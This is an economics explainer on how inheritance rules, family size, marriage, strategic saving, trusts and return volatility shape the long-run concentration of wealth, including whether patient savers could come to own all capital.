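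Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits everything. Menchik (1977), in *Primogeniture, Equal Sharing, and the U.S. Distribution of Wealth*, reports that in Stiglitz's 1969 model this leads to a version of the thick-topped Pareto distribution instead of equality. Frederic Pryor's 1973 simulations also produce more inequality under primogeniture. When two-child families consume all their income, the Gini coefficient of income settles at about 0.06 under equal sharing and 0.31 under primogeniture. In a variant that includes three-child families, giving one child half the estate and the others a quarter each produces almost as much equality as equal sharing.

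Primogeniture also makes a family's fortune depend on a single heir in each generation. In the earlier example, nine heirs in a row had only a 39% chance of all being patient. Dividing each generation's estate equally among three heirs insures the family against a spendthrift heir. Patient branches can still expect to receive 39% of what is passed on, but at least one branch will almost certainly stay patient throughout.

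Equal sharing seems to be the norm in the United States, even among the rich. Menchik studied 379 Connecticut estates, mostly from the 1930s and 1940s, each worth at least $40,000 at the time. Of the 173 families with two children, 62.5% split the inheritance exactly equally, and the smaller share averaged 45%. Sons received no more than daughters, and firstborns no more than their siblings. Connecticut's tax gave parents no reason to divide their estates equally, so these figures probably reflect what parents wanted. But in Britain, Josiah Wedgwood found in 1928 that very wealthy parents usually favored sons, and often one son.

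### Differences in family size

Even when parents divide their estates equally among their children, inheritances differ if some families have more children than others. When two equally rich people marry and have two children, each child can inherit as much as each parent owned. An only child can inherit twice as much, while each of three children can inherit only two thirds as much. The earlier example therefore overstates how much a fortune is diluted when heirs marry well. If each of the three heirs marries someone with an equal inheritance, each new couple has 1.62 times the original fortune instead of 0.81.

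Cowell and Van de Gaer (2025), in *Condorcet was wrong, Pareto was right*, show that the sizes of families largely determine how unequal wealth becomes in the long run. Cowell (2026), in *Demographic Change and Intergenerational Wealth Transmission*, gives the formula for a simple version of the model. Let b be the amount that parents leave, including returns, for each unit of their own wealth, and let p(k) be the fraction of couples with k children. If couples have two children on average and b is between one half and one, the Pareto exponent α of the wealth distribution solves

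b^(−α) = Σ p(k) · (k/2)^(1−α)

Suppose b is 0.8, half of couples have two children, and the rest are equally likely to have one or three. The exponent is then about 3.8. If only a fifth of couples have two children, it falls to about 3.0, so wealth is more unequal at the top. Each fortune would shrink by a fifth per generation if every family had two children, but a line of only children multiplies its fortune by 1.6 each generation.

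Everyone in this model has the same preferences, so a family can build a great fortune by having few children for several generations, without being unusually patient. Cowell also simulates China's one-child policy with 100,000 households. The Gini coefficient of lifetime wealth rises from 0.05 to 0.09 after two generations and to 0.28 in the long run. Longer lives partly offset the effect of smaller families, because people who expect a longer old age leave smaller bequests. The simulated economy starts out far more equal than any real one, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

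### Who marries whom

Marriage can undo or reinforce the effects of dividing estates. In Alan Blinder's 1973 model, each couple has one son and one daughter and consumes all its income, so only inheritance and marriage change the distribution of wealth. If parents divide their estates equally, a new couple's wealth is the average of what the two sets of parents owned. The table, based on figures that Menchik reproduces, shows how many generations inequality takes to halve.

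| Correlation between spouses' wealth | Equal division | 80% to one child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 10.4 | 16.6 |

If the rich marry only people exactly as rich as themselves, inequality never falls, no matter how parents divide their estates. Blinder concluded that inheritance and marriage can sustain inequality but not create it. Isaac (2014), in *The Intergenerational Propagation of Wealth Inequality*, shows that this conclusion depends heavily on Blinder's demographic assumptions. In Cowell and Van de Gaer's model, for example, inheritance can create inequality even among people who start out equal, once families differ in size.

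Whether patient people marry impatient people matters more for a takeover than whether the rich marry the poor. Suppose a tenth of people are patient, their wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than other people's, and 2% of owners die each year. If everyone marries at random and each child is as patient as one parent chosen at random, patient people end up with about 59% of all wealth. If patient people marry only each other and all their children are patient, their share keeps rising because marriage and inheritance do not dilute it. The 59% is probably too high, because a patient person with an impatient spouse may save less than they would alone.

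Fagereng, Guiso and Pistaferri, in *Marriage, Assortative Mating and Wealth Inequality*, use data on the whole population of Norway and find that spouses match on their own wealth rather than their parents'. They also match on the returns they earn, about as strongly as on wealth. This could bring patient people together, since saving is one way to become rich before marriage. But wealth and returns don't directly measure patience.

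### When differences in fertility matter

Equal division breaks up large fortunes faster if rich families have more children than poor ones, and more slowly if they have fewer. In Menchik's sample, the median bequest per child was about $42,000 in families with two children and under $9,000 in families with seven. Multiplying these medians by the number of children gives totals of roughly $84,000 and $61,000, so most of the gap comes from dividing estates among more people.

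If patient people have more children, and those children inherit their patience, patient people become a larger part of the population and earn a larger share of wages. They could eventually account for almost all consumption, even if nobody can borrow, because almost everyone would be descended from them.

Stefanski and Trew (2020) model this in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*. In their model, parents value their children's future wellbeing, so patient parents want more children, and those children inherit their patience and equal shares of the family's capital. The model reproduces most of the fall in real interest rates from around 12% in the fourteenth century to just over 1% today.

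Stefanski and Trew's evidence for the mechanism is less convincing than their model's fit. In a German survey of around 30,000 people, those who rated themselves as more patient had more children, after controlling for age and income. But raising children may make people more patient, and one modern survey is weak evidence about medieval families. Stefanski and Trew also cite evidence that richer English families had more children around 1600, which fits their model but could have other causes.

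This kind of selection is also very slow. Suppose patient people are 1% of the population and have 2.5 children per couple, while everyone else has 2. If patient people marry each other and a generation lasts 30 years, it takes about 620 years for them to become half the population.

### How long large fortunes have lasted

Turnover on lists of the richest people exaggerates how much wealth families lose. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu (2015) found that only 34 of the 400 Americans on the first Forbes list, published in 1982, were still on the list in 2014. But most of those who were old in 1982 had died by then, and if four heirs divide a billion dollars, all four may fall below the cutoff even though the family has lost nothing.

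Studies of surnames follow families for longer and find more persistence. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (2015), Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins use the estates of 18,869 people with rare surnames. They estimate that between 70% and 75% of a family's proportional advantage in wealth survives each generation. If 72% survives, a family with ten times the typical wealth would have about five times as much after one generation and 1.6 times as much after five.

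Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's tax census of 1427 to tax records from 2011. They found that the families with the highest earnings in 2011 were already near the top almost six centuries earlier. But the remaining advantage is small. A family whose ancestors earned ten times as much as others would now earn roughly 10% more.

These findings are compatible because individual fortunes dissipate within a few generations, while families keep some of their advantage for much longer. Some of this advantage doesn't depend on inherited capital. Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that the grandchildren of China's pre-revolutionary elite earn about 16% more than other people, although the revolution had confiscated their families' land and other assets. Persistent status is therefore poor evidence that a family has kept its capital.

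Even in the English estimate, rich families' advantage shrinks by more than a quarter each generation, whereas in a takeover the patient families' advantage would grow. But the estimate doesn't rule out a takeover, because it averages over all rich families, and a few very patient ones could behave differently. It also measures wealth per person, so a family with many children could own a growing share of the economy while appearing to decline. In addition, estate duty, which reached 80% on the largest English estates after the Second World War, reduced fortunes regardless of how patient their owners were.

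Past conditions might not last either. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that the shocks that reset fortunes, such as wars and spendthrift heirs, could disappear if the world became more stable or people gained more control over the wealth they leave behind.

### What keeps a fortune whole

Families have long used the law to prevent heirs from selling or dividing an estate. Under an entail, land passed down a fixed line of heirs, and each holder could spend the income but not sell the land. English landowners did much the same with the strict settlement, which father and son usually had to renew each generation. In 1882, Parliament gave the current holder of settled land the power to sell it, although the proceeds stayed in trust.

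An entail can preserve a fortune without making it grow. If each holder spends all the income and the land's price stays the same, the estate's share of an economy growing by 2% a year halves every 35 years. To take over all wealth, the holders would have to reinvest income as well as protect capital.

Abolishing entails doesn't necessarily reduce concentration either. The French revolutionaries banned them in 1792, and the Civil Code of 1804 reserved most of an estate for the children in equal parts. Yet the richest 1% increased their share of French wealth from less than half in 1807 to more than half by 1913, according to estimates by Thomas Piketty, Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal. A century of equal division was not enough to offset other forces, such as industrialization.

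A trust can go further than an entail, because its founder can order the trustees to reinvest the income. When the merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left about £600,000 to accumulate until every male descendant then alive had died, which took until 1856. At 5% a year, the money would have grown almost eighteenfold, but lawsuits and poor management used up most of the gains, and his heirs received little more than the original sum. Parliament responded to his will in 1800 by limiting most new trusts of this kind to 21 years of accumulation.

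The limits have since loosened. New private trusts in England can now accumulate income for up to 125 years. With a 2-point growth advantage, a trust that started with 1% of all wealth would own about 11% by the end of that period. Several American states allow trusts to last forever. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach (2005) estimated that about $100 billion had moved by 2003 to states that had abolished the old time limit and did not tax trusts set up by outsiders.

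A foundation has no heirs, so what matters is how much it has to spend:

growth of the fund = return − payout − running costs

If a foundation earns 5% a year and has costs of 1%, it can pay out 2% a year and keep its share of an economy that grows 2% a year. But American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investments each year, and at that rate the foundation's share halves in about 23 years. The payout rule can therefore make even a very patient foundation spend like a household with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 5%.

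But university endowments generally have no such minimum, and foundations have been able to meet theirs by giving to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no fixed schedule for spending the money. Judging whether a foundation could take part in a takeover therefore requires following its grants until someone spends the money.

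## Check whether savers are large enough to lower their own returns

A foundation that never divides its fortune may eventually own so much that its saving lowers the interest rate it earns. Each machine it adds makes those it already owns less profitable, so it may stop saving while the interest rate is still above its discount rate. That higher rate gives less patient people a reason to own capital too.

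Only very large savers have this reason to hold back. An owner of 1% of an economy's capital has almost no such reason, even if a hundred owners of that size together own all of it.

### Why a large owner stops early

The baseline treats every household as a price-taker, and Mitra and Sorger keep this assumption even though their economy has a finite number of households. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model* (Pichler and Sorger, 2006) credits *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model* (Sorger, 2002) with the objection that if a few rational households came to own all the capital, they would notice their influence on its return, so the result undermines the price-taking assumption it rests on.

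Suppose the interest rate is 10% minus 1 percentage point for each unit of capital in the economy, and two households have discount rates of 2% and 3%. If both take the interest rate as given, the patient household saves until the rate falls to 2%, at which point it owns all 8 units of capital.

Now suppose each household counts its effect on the interest rate. If it owns k units and adds one more, it earns r on the new unit but loses 1 point on each of the k units it already had. In a steady state, it has no reason to save more or less when

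r + r′(K) · k = ρ

Here K is the total capital stock and r′(K) is the change in the interest rate when K rises by one unit, which is −1 percentage point in this example. The patient household therefore holds r − 2 units and the other holds r − 3. Together they hold 2r − 5 units, and the total capital stock at an interest rate of r is 10 − r units, so 2r − 5 = 10 − r. This gives an interest rate of 5%, with 3 units for the patient household and 2 for the other.

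More capital also raises wages. Whatever the existing units lose when someone adds a new one goes to workers, so an extra unit raises total wages by 1 point times K. If each household supplies half the labor and counts this gain as well, the condition becomes

r − k + K/2 = ρ

Adding the two households' conditions gives 2r = 5, so the interest rate is 2.5%. The patient household owns 4.25 of the 7.5 units of capital, and the other owns 3.25.

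| What each household counts | Interest rate | Patient household's capital | Other household's capital | Other household's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (price-taking) | 2% | 8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Its effect on the interest rate | 5% | 3 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Its effect on the interest rate and its wage | 2.5% | 4.25 | 3.25 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the less patient household owns 40% of the capital but consumes hardly more than when it owned nothing, because the economy has less capital and this cuts the household's wage by more than half. In the third row, the household holds capital even though the interest rate is below its discount rate, because its saving also raises its wage.

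A large owner that limits its saving can hurt everyone else. If the less patient household had a discount rate above 6% and both households took wages as given, the patient household would still own all the capital but would stop accumulating at 4 units. Wages would then be a quarter of what they are under price-taking, so the other household would be much poorer than in Becker's steady state.

### What the models assume about other savers

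A large household's best choice also depends on what it expects others to do, and the main papers on this question make different assumptions.

In Sorger's 2002 paper, each household knows how the interest rate depends on total capital but takes wages as given. At the start, it commits to a whole path of saving, knowing the paths the others have chosen. Economists call this an open-loop equilibrium. Sorger gives examples of steady states in which all households own capital, as in the second row of the table.

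In 2004, Robert Becker extended these examples to any Cobb-Douglas economy, where capital's share of output stays the same whatever the size of the capital stock. He found the exact condition under which the most patient household still owns everything. He and Foias then studied how the open-loop economy changes over time. According to Pichler and Sorger, all of this work covers only two households.

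In such an economy, the less patient household ends up with nothing only if it is very impatient. In the two-household economy from earlier sections, the patient household has a discount rate of 3%. If both households take wages as given, the steady-state condition implies that the other household owns some capital unless its discount rate is 19% or more.

*Strategic saving decisions in the infinite-horizon model* (Sorger, 2008) keeps the fixed plans but allows any number of households and lets them take into account their effect on wages, as in the third row.

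No household wants to abandon its fixed plan as long as the others follow theirs, but the plans don't include a sensible response if someone deviates. *Wealth distribution and aggregate time-preference* (Pichler and Sorger, 2009) therefore drops the commitment to fixed plans. Each household sees how much capital everyone owns and follows a rule that sets its saving accordingly, knowing the others' rules. In the resulting Markov-perfect equilibrium, less patient households still own capital in the steady state.

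In the main example of the 2006 working paper, two households supply equal labor and have discount rates of about 6.4% and 9.9%. If they acted as price-takers, they would accumulate 12.1 units of capital, all owned by the more patient household. With fixed plans, total capital is 9.7 units, and the less patient household owns 29% of it. When the households can respond to each other, the less patient household's share is 26%.

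The patient household probably gains from its influence over its rival. In one case that Pichler and Sorger plot, a household with little capital consumes more when the other household has more capital. If the less patient household behaves this way, some of the patient household's saving replaces its rival's instead of adding to the total, so the interest rate falls less.

Whether households account for their effect on wages matters more in this example than whether they can commit. If both households took wages as given, as in Sorger's 2002 version, the same steady-state calculation would give a total of only 5.3 units and an interest rate of 14% instead of 8%. Readers should therefore check which version of the model a number comes from before using it.

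The next table shows what happens in the Markov-perfect version as the gap in patience widens.

| Discount rates | Less patient household's share of capital | Total capital | Total capital under price-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% and 8.7% | 42% | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 6.4% and 9.9% | 26% | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| 5.3% and 11.1% | 12% | 9.8 | 14.2 |

The more patient household owned more capital in every example, even when the two discount rates were almost identical. The split also depends on how fast each household's marginal utility falls as it consumes more, although this speed has no effect on the steady state under price-taking or fixed plans. Varying it moves the less patient household's share in the main example between about 25% and 29%.

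These are computed examples for two households, not general theorems. They also show that a household with no wealth today may own capital later. In one simulation, both households start with more capital than they want to keep. The less patient one sells everything, then starts saving again once the patient household has sold enough capital to make the interest rate high enough.

### How large is large enough

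The version that counts wages can be rewritten in terms of shares:

r − ρ = d · (household's share of capital − household's share of wages)

A 1% rise in the capital stock lowers the interest rate by d/100, so d measures how steeply returns diminish. A household whose share of capital equals its share of wages has no reason to limit its saving, because it gains as much on its wages as it loses on its capital when the interest rate falls. This is why Pichler and Sorger find that strategic behavior makes no difference in the long run if all households are identical.

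A foundation has no wages, so only its share of capital matters. In the two-household economy, d is 6 points when the interest rate is 4%. A foundation with 1% of the capital would stop saving only when the interest rate came within 0.06 points of its discount rate. With 10%, it would stop when the gap was 0.6 points. If its discount rate were 3%, it would stop once it owned a sixth of all capital, assuming others did not respond to its saving.

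This effect should be compared with the gap in patience. The table uses the linear example again, with discount rates of 2% and 3%, and splits each household into several equal ones that decide independently.

| Savers of each type | Interest rate, counting returns only | Less patient savers' share of capital | Interest rate, counting wages too | Less patient savers' share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
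| 1 | 5% | 40% | 2.5% | 43% |
| 2 | 4% | 33% | 2.5% | 37% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 13% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 7 | 3% | 0% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

With eight savers of each type, the most patient own everything in both versions. Pichler and Sorger argue that rational households should account for their influence on prices even when there are many of them. Their argument is logically correct, but with a hundred savers of each type, accounting for this influence changes the interest rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

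Dividing estates can therefore make a takeover more likely. A single family office that owned a third of all capital would have good reason to stop saving. If 243 heirs owned the same third in equal parts and decided separately, each would hold only 0.14% and would act almost like a price-taker. They would accumulate more capital together than the family office would have done, unless they agreed to hold back. (Whether AI agents could coordinate in this way is a question for the section on AI owners.)

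An investment fund's size is a poor measure of market power over saving, because its manager may control trillions that belong to millions of people, each of whom decides how much to save. Pichler and Sorger suggest that the large households in their model could be countries or powerful ethnic or regional groups, but that interpretation holds only if somebody controls how much the whole group saves. A sovereign wealth fund is closer to such a household, since one government decides how much to put into it.

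Someone who owns half the capital of a small country can invest abroad when returns at home fall, so the relevant measure is their share of the world's capital. If returns to capital do not diminish, as might happen after full automation, d is zero and even someone who owned all the capital would have no reason to save less to keep returns up.

### A large saver among many small ones

In the examples so far, the less patient savers are as large as the patient ones. A more realistic case may be one patient foundation among millions of small savers who ignore their effect on the interest rate.

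Suppose the foundation's discount rate is 2%, the small savers' is 3%, and the interest rate depends on capital as in the linear example. As long as the small savers own capital in the steady state, the interest rate is 3% and total capital is 7 units. If the foundation assumes that nobody will respond to its saving, it stops accumulating at 1 unit, and the small savers own the other 6. At that point, the return on another unit, minus the resulting loss on the unit the foundation already owns, equals its 2% discount rate.

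But they would respond. If the foundation saved another unit, the interest rate would fall below 3% and the small savers would gradually sell until it recovered. The foundation would lose income on its existing capital only in the meantime. If small savers offset a of every 100 extra units each year, and the foundation values the lost income at its own discount rate, then roughly

foundation's capital = 1 + a/2

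If the other owners take 20 years to offset half of the foundation's extra saving, it stops at about 2.7 of the 7 units. If they take less than about six years, it keeps buying until it owns all 7. It then stops, because nobody is left to sell when it buys more. A dominant company can do much the same by setting its price just low enough to keep competitors out of a market.

This calculation is rough because the speed of the response would depend on how people expected the foundation to behave. Six years seems fast, though, since the household in an earlier example, whose discount rate was a percentage point above the interest rate, took about 39 years to spend its savings. A foundation facing savers like that household would probably stop well short of owning everything, but it could still end up with far more than the fixed-plan model predicts.

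### When an owner's return falls or rises with its wealth

A progressive income tax can produce a similar division of capital without market power, because it lowers an owner's after-tax return as the owner's income rises. At an interest rate of 5%, a household with a discount rate of 2% stops saving when its marginal tax rate reaches 60%, and one with a discount rate of 3% stops at 40%. Sorger shows that such a tax allows infinitely many steady states in which all households own capital.

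Market power over customers can instead raise a large saver's returns. *Market power, growth, and wealth inequality* (Impullitti and Rendahl, 2025) traces rising American wealth inequality to barriers that keep new firms out of markets. These barriers let established firms charge more above their costs, which raises their profits and value. In the paper's results, the richest 0.1% of households consume 30% more, while the bottom 80% lose. A family that owns a monopoly may therefore earn more than the competitive return on capital. The models of large savers leave this out because they assume that firms compete.

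### A race for future wages

Strategic saving can also mean saving more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labor at some unknown date. From then on, wages go to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns on that date:

household's share of AI labor is proportional to (household's capital)^λ

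If λ is 0, everyone gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

These households are too small to affect the interest rate. They save because capital gives them a claim on future wages as well as its ordinary return. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI replaces labor next year, and that all wages after that are worth five times as much as all capital. With a λ of 1, an extra pound of capital has a 2% chance of bringing five pounds' worth of future wages, or ten pence on average. This adds 10 percentage points to the return on capital, if we ignore that a pound may be worth less to people once they are richer. Lending money brings no such claim, so lenders demand a much higher interest rate.

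Maresca takes the probabilities from two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and assumes that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when the change comes. The table shows interest rates in the first year.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
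| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Most of the increase comes from having a race at all, not from how strongly it favors the rich. Households start out saving about 80% of output when λ is 1, whereas when λ is 0 they expect to be much richer later and spend some of their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. Since all households are identical and save the same amount, none gains a larger share, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

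Maresca calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects that borrowing limits or more gradual automation would make them more plausible. The more basic problem is that the model fixes the total amount of AI labor. If people could build more AI systems after the change, as they build machines, a household that arrived late could still buy some, so households would have less reason to race. Maresca leaves this case to future work.

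The model also fixes the chance of the change coming in any given year, regardless of how much people save. In practice, savings could pay for data centers and bring the change forward. Heavy saving would then benefit all households, so it might not be the collective mistake that the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma suggests. Maresca also acknowledges that the forecasts come from people who follow AI unusually closely, so the interest rates in the table describe what might happen if most households came to share those people's beliefs.

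All households in the model are equally patient and start with equal wealth, so it cannot show whether patient agents would accumulate more wealth than others. If patient agents were already richer when the change came, they would receive a larger share of what used to be other people's wages. But an extra 10 percentage points of return would outweigh most differences in patience, so an impatient household that expected the change could easily save more than a patient one that did not.

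## Check how much luck there is in returns

So far, we have assumed that savers know in advance what their capital will earn. Actual fortunes consist of companies, houses and shares whose returns vary, and this luck can hold back a patient owner or make an impatient one very rich. Judging its effect requires comparing how fast fortunes grow with how fast death, division and new income break them up.

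### Why a risky fortune grows more slowly than its average return

Suppose a fortune gains 30% in a good year and loses 20% in a bad one, and both are equally likely. The average return is 5%, but one good year and one bad year turn 100 into only 104, so the fortune typically grows by about 2% a year. In general,

typical growth ≈ average return − spending rate − σ²/2

Here σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly return. In the example it is 25%, so risk lowers growth by about 3 percentage points a year. A volatility of 10% would lower growth by only half a point.

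Now suppose a patient owner with a discount rate of 1% has everything in one company, which returns 6% a year on average with a volatility of 30%. A less patient owner with a discount rate of 3% spreads the same amount over many such companies, which reduces the volatility to 10%. With logarithmic utility, the patient owner's fortune typically grows by 0.5% a year and the other's by 2.5%. After a century, the less patient owner is typically about seven times as rich, and the patient one has only about a one in four chance of being ahead. (How much risk an owner should take is a matter for the next section.)

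A large group of patient owners, each with a different company, does much better than its typical member. The group's total wealth grows by 5% a year, compared with 3% for the less patient, because a few very successful companies make up for the disappointing ones. Patient people can therefore take over as a group even if most of them fall behind.

The group's total wealth grows at the average rate only while the group is large enough to include those successes. This lasts roughly 2 · ln(number of owners)/σ² years, which is about 150 years for a thousand owners and 300 for a million. After that, a few fortunes make up most of the total, and its growth slows toward that of a typical member's wealth unless the owners pool their risks.

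### Luck alone can concentrate all wealth

Wealth can concentrate even if everyone is equally patient. *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz and Fernholz, 2014) models immortal households with identical preferences, wages and investment skill. Each household can invest in a safe asset or in a risky one of its own, such as a family business, whose risk it cannot share with others. Households can also borrow against future wages, as in Bewley's economy, so wages do not guarantee anyone a minimum level of consumption.

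In this model, the richest household's share of all wealth, averaged over time, tends to 100%. Another household eventually overtakes the richest, however large the lead, although the wait can become longer and longer. If households differed in patience, the same one would stay the richest.

Fernholz and Fernholz also simulate a million households that start with equal wealth. If the volatility of their total wealth is 10%, the richest 1% own about half of all wealth after 500 years and nearly 80% after 1,000. At 20%, they own more than a third within a century and almost all of it within 600 years. At 5%, they own just under a quarter after 1,000 years. Concentration depends on the square of volatility multiplied by the time elapsed, so halving the volatility makes the process take four times as long.

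This volatility is that of a household's total wealth, and it can rise when the household's investments become safer. In the main version of the model, the risky asset has a volatility of 20%, and households invest cautiously enough that their total wealth has a volatility of 10%. If the asset's volatility fell to 10%, they would put four times as much into it, and the volatility of their total wealth would double. Wealth would then concentrate faster, although someone who looked only at how risky businesses are would expect it to concentrate more slowly.

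Anything that makes large fortunes grow proportionally more slowly than small ones stops the process. How much parents leave does not matter by itself. If rich parents pass on 98% of their wealth and poor parents 99%, inheritance gradually reduces inequality, but if everybody passes on 1% and the heirs have no other income, nobody's share changes.

### How new income stabilizes the distribution

Heirs usually have income besides what they inherit. *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy in Economies With Finitely Lived Agents* (Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu, 2011) models families whose members die, leave bequests and face risks to their wages and capital income. It shows that wealth settles into a stationary distribution with a Pareto upper tail, and that capital income risk, not wage risk, determines how thick the tail is. This fits Stachurski and Toda's proof that wage risk alone cannot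 make wealth more unequal than income at the very top.

In a simple version of such a model, each generation's wealth follows

heir's wealth = φ · parent's wealth + new income

Here φ (phi) is the random factor by which a fortune grows or shrinks between one generation and the next, after spending and relative to the size of the economy. As in Stiglitz's model, new income lets poorer families catch up. The Pareto exponent α is the number that solves

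average of φ^α = 1

Suppose a generation lasts 30 years, returns have a volatility of 15% a year, and a typical fortune shrinks by 40% between generations. The exponent is then about 1.5, close to estimates for actual wealth. A few very lucky families raise the average, so the average fortune shrinks by only 16%. If a typical fortune shrank by 25% instead, the average fortune would grow by 5% each generation. Total wealth would then outgrow the economy, and the distribution could not stabilize with a finite total.

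Fernholz and Fernholz use this condition to show that bequests stabilize the distribution only if the desire to leave them is weak enough. A very patient dynasty that wants to pass on nearly everything could therefore keep increasing its share of wealth despite new income.

Benhabib and colleagues find that taxes on estates and capital income can reduce inequality significantly. A flat estate tax does this by making inheritances less important relative to wages. Without new income, it would take the same fraction from everyone and leave their shares unchanged. In the example, a 20% tax on all estates would raise the exponent from 1.5 to 2.2 if families' saving behavior and the interest rate stayed the same.

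### Calculating the Pareto exponent

A second version replaces generations with a constant death rate, which makes it easier to compare luck with patience. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) give the formula in *The Dynamics of Inequality*. Let g be the average growth of an owner's fortune minus the growth of the economy, σ the volatility of the fortune's growth, and d the yearly rate at which owners die and newcomers with ordinary wealth replace them.

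In a Pareto distribution, the number of people falls by about α% for every 1% step up in wealth. The number at any high level changes for three reasons:

- Typical growth, g − σ²/2, moves people up from the level below, where there are more of them. This adds α · (g − σ²/2) a year.
- Luck moves people in both directions. The level below has more extra people than the level above lacks, so more people arrive than leave. This adds α² · σ²/2.
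- Death removes d.

In a stationary distribution, arrivals and departures cancel:

α · (g − σ²/2) + α² · σ²/2 = d

Writing m for typical growth, g − σ²/2, the positive solution is

α = [−m + √(m² + 2σ²d)] / σ²

Suppose fortunes grow 1% a year faster than the economy on average, with a volatility of 15% and a death rate of 2%. The typical fortune then shrinks by 0.125% a year relative to the economy, and the Pareto exponent α is about 1.39. If the whole distribution is Pareto, the richest 1% own 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of all wealth, or about 27%.

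Published versions of this formula often use typical growth rather than average growth. Entering the average of 1% in one of those versions gives an exponent of 0.96, which leads to the wrong conclusion that wealth could not stabilize.

The 27% figure is also based on the assumption that something, such as a minimum income, keeps wealth above a floor. The *Supplement to "The Dynamics of Inequality"* shows that death and a floor together make the whole distribution Pareto, while death alone makes only the top and bottom follow Pareto-like laws. Without a floor, the top 1% would own about 29% of all wealth if everyone started with the same amount.

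The next table shows the share of the richest 1% for other values, with a death rate of 2% and a floor.

| Average growth above the economy's | No luck | 15% volatility | 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 11% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| 1% | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 32% | 50% | 71% |
| 1.9% | 79% | 86% | 93% |
| 2% | no stable share | no stable share | no stable share |

In the first column, people differ only in how long they have owned their fortunes. Luck adds to this inequality in every other column, but it has no effect on the last row, because the distribution does not stabilize once average growth reaches the death rate, whatever the volatility.

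If the owners in the main example become more patient and their discount rate falls by 1 percentage point, then with logarithmic utility their fortunes grow by 2% a year relative to the economy. This growth offsets the 2% of wealth that deaths remove each year, so existing wealth doesn't shrink, and every newcomer adds to it. Without a floor, living owners' average wealth is twice what newcomers start with when fortunes grow by 1% a year, 20 times as much at 1.9%, and rises without limit at 2%.

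As in Blanchard's model, the interest rate would then fall until the growth rate of fortunes was again below the death rate of their owners. The lower interest rate would also slow or reverse the growth of less patient people's fortunes, so the patient group's share would rise even though the distribution eventually became stable.

Here too, deaths count only if they break up fortunes or pass them to less patient heirs. If half of all estates pass whole to equally patient heirs, a death rate of 2% counts as 1%, and growth of 1% is enough to make the distribution fail.

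### How much returns differ between people

Norway taxes wealth, so people there have to report what they own each year. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses these records to measure what all Norwegian taxpayers earned on their net worth from 2005 to 2015. The average real return, weighted by wealth, was 3.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.6%. The study's headline standard deviation across individuals is 22.1%.

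Someone richer than 90% of the population earned a return about 18 percentage points higher than someone richer than 10%, or 10 points higher after tax. But this gap is a poor measure of how much faster large fortunes grow than moderate ones, because many people at the bottom have debts, and the interest makes their returns negative. Returns also rise with wealth among people who own more than they owe, most steeply at the very top.

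How long the differences last matters more for a takeover. Fagereng and colleagues estimate that the part of each person's return that stays the same from year to year has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Because yearly luck partly cancels out while a lasting advantage compounds, 15% yearly volatility over 30 years spreads fortunes apart only as much as lasting differences of 2.7 points would. If the Norwegian differences lasted that long, they would matter more than yearly luck and more than most of the patience gaps discussed so far.

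Eleven years of data cannot show that differences in returns are permanent. A lucky decade can also look like lasting skill. With annual volatility of 15%, luck alone would give 11-year average returns a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. The best evidence that some of the differences are real comes from bank deposits, on which some people persistently earned more than others. Risk could not explain this, because the state insured all deposits.

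Returns are also correlated between parents and children, although children whose parents have the highest returns tend to earn returns closer to the average. This partly supports the assumption by Benhabib and colleagues that each household draws a rate of return at birth, keeps it for life and passes some of the advantage on to its children.

In *Rich Pickings*, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) study Swedish households and attribute most of the differences in expected returns to risks that affect the whole market. Households in the top 0.01% can expect to earn about as much above the safe interest rate as the stock market does. According to an earlier summary of this research, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, risky assets make up 21% of the median household's holdings and 95% of those of the top 0.01%.

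The Swedish study estimates what households could expect to earn given the risks they took, while the Norwegian study records what they actually earned. Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters a great deal but find that it does not explain all the differences in returns, which also vary with education, for example.

A market-wide risk hits all rich owners at once, so a crash reduces the rich's share of wealth but does little to change who is richest among them. The volatility in the exponent formula should therefore include only the risks that owners do not share. Bach and colleagues find that these risks don't persist from year to year but still make long-run returns differ substantially among the very rich.

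Good estimates of that volatility are scarce. Gabaix and colleagues cite an estimate of 18%, based on Swedish wealth tax statistics, and an argument for 30%. With growth of 1% and a death rate of 2%, a volatility of 18% gives the top 1% a 33% share of wealth, and a volatility of 30% gives them 53%. The 33% happens to match the American figure, but this isn't evidence for the model, because a slightly different growth rate would give a different share.

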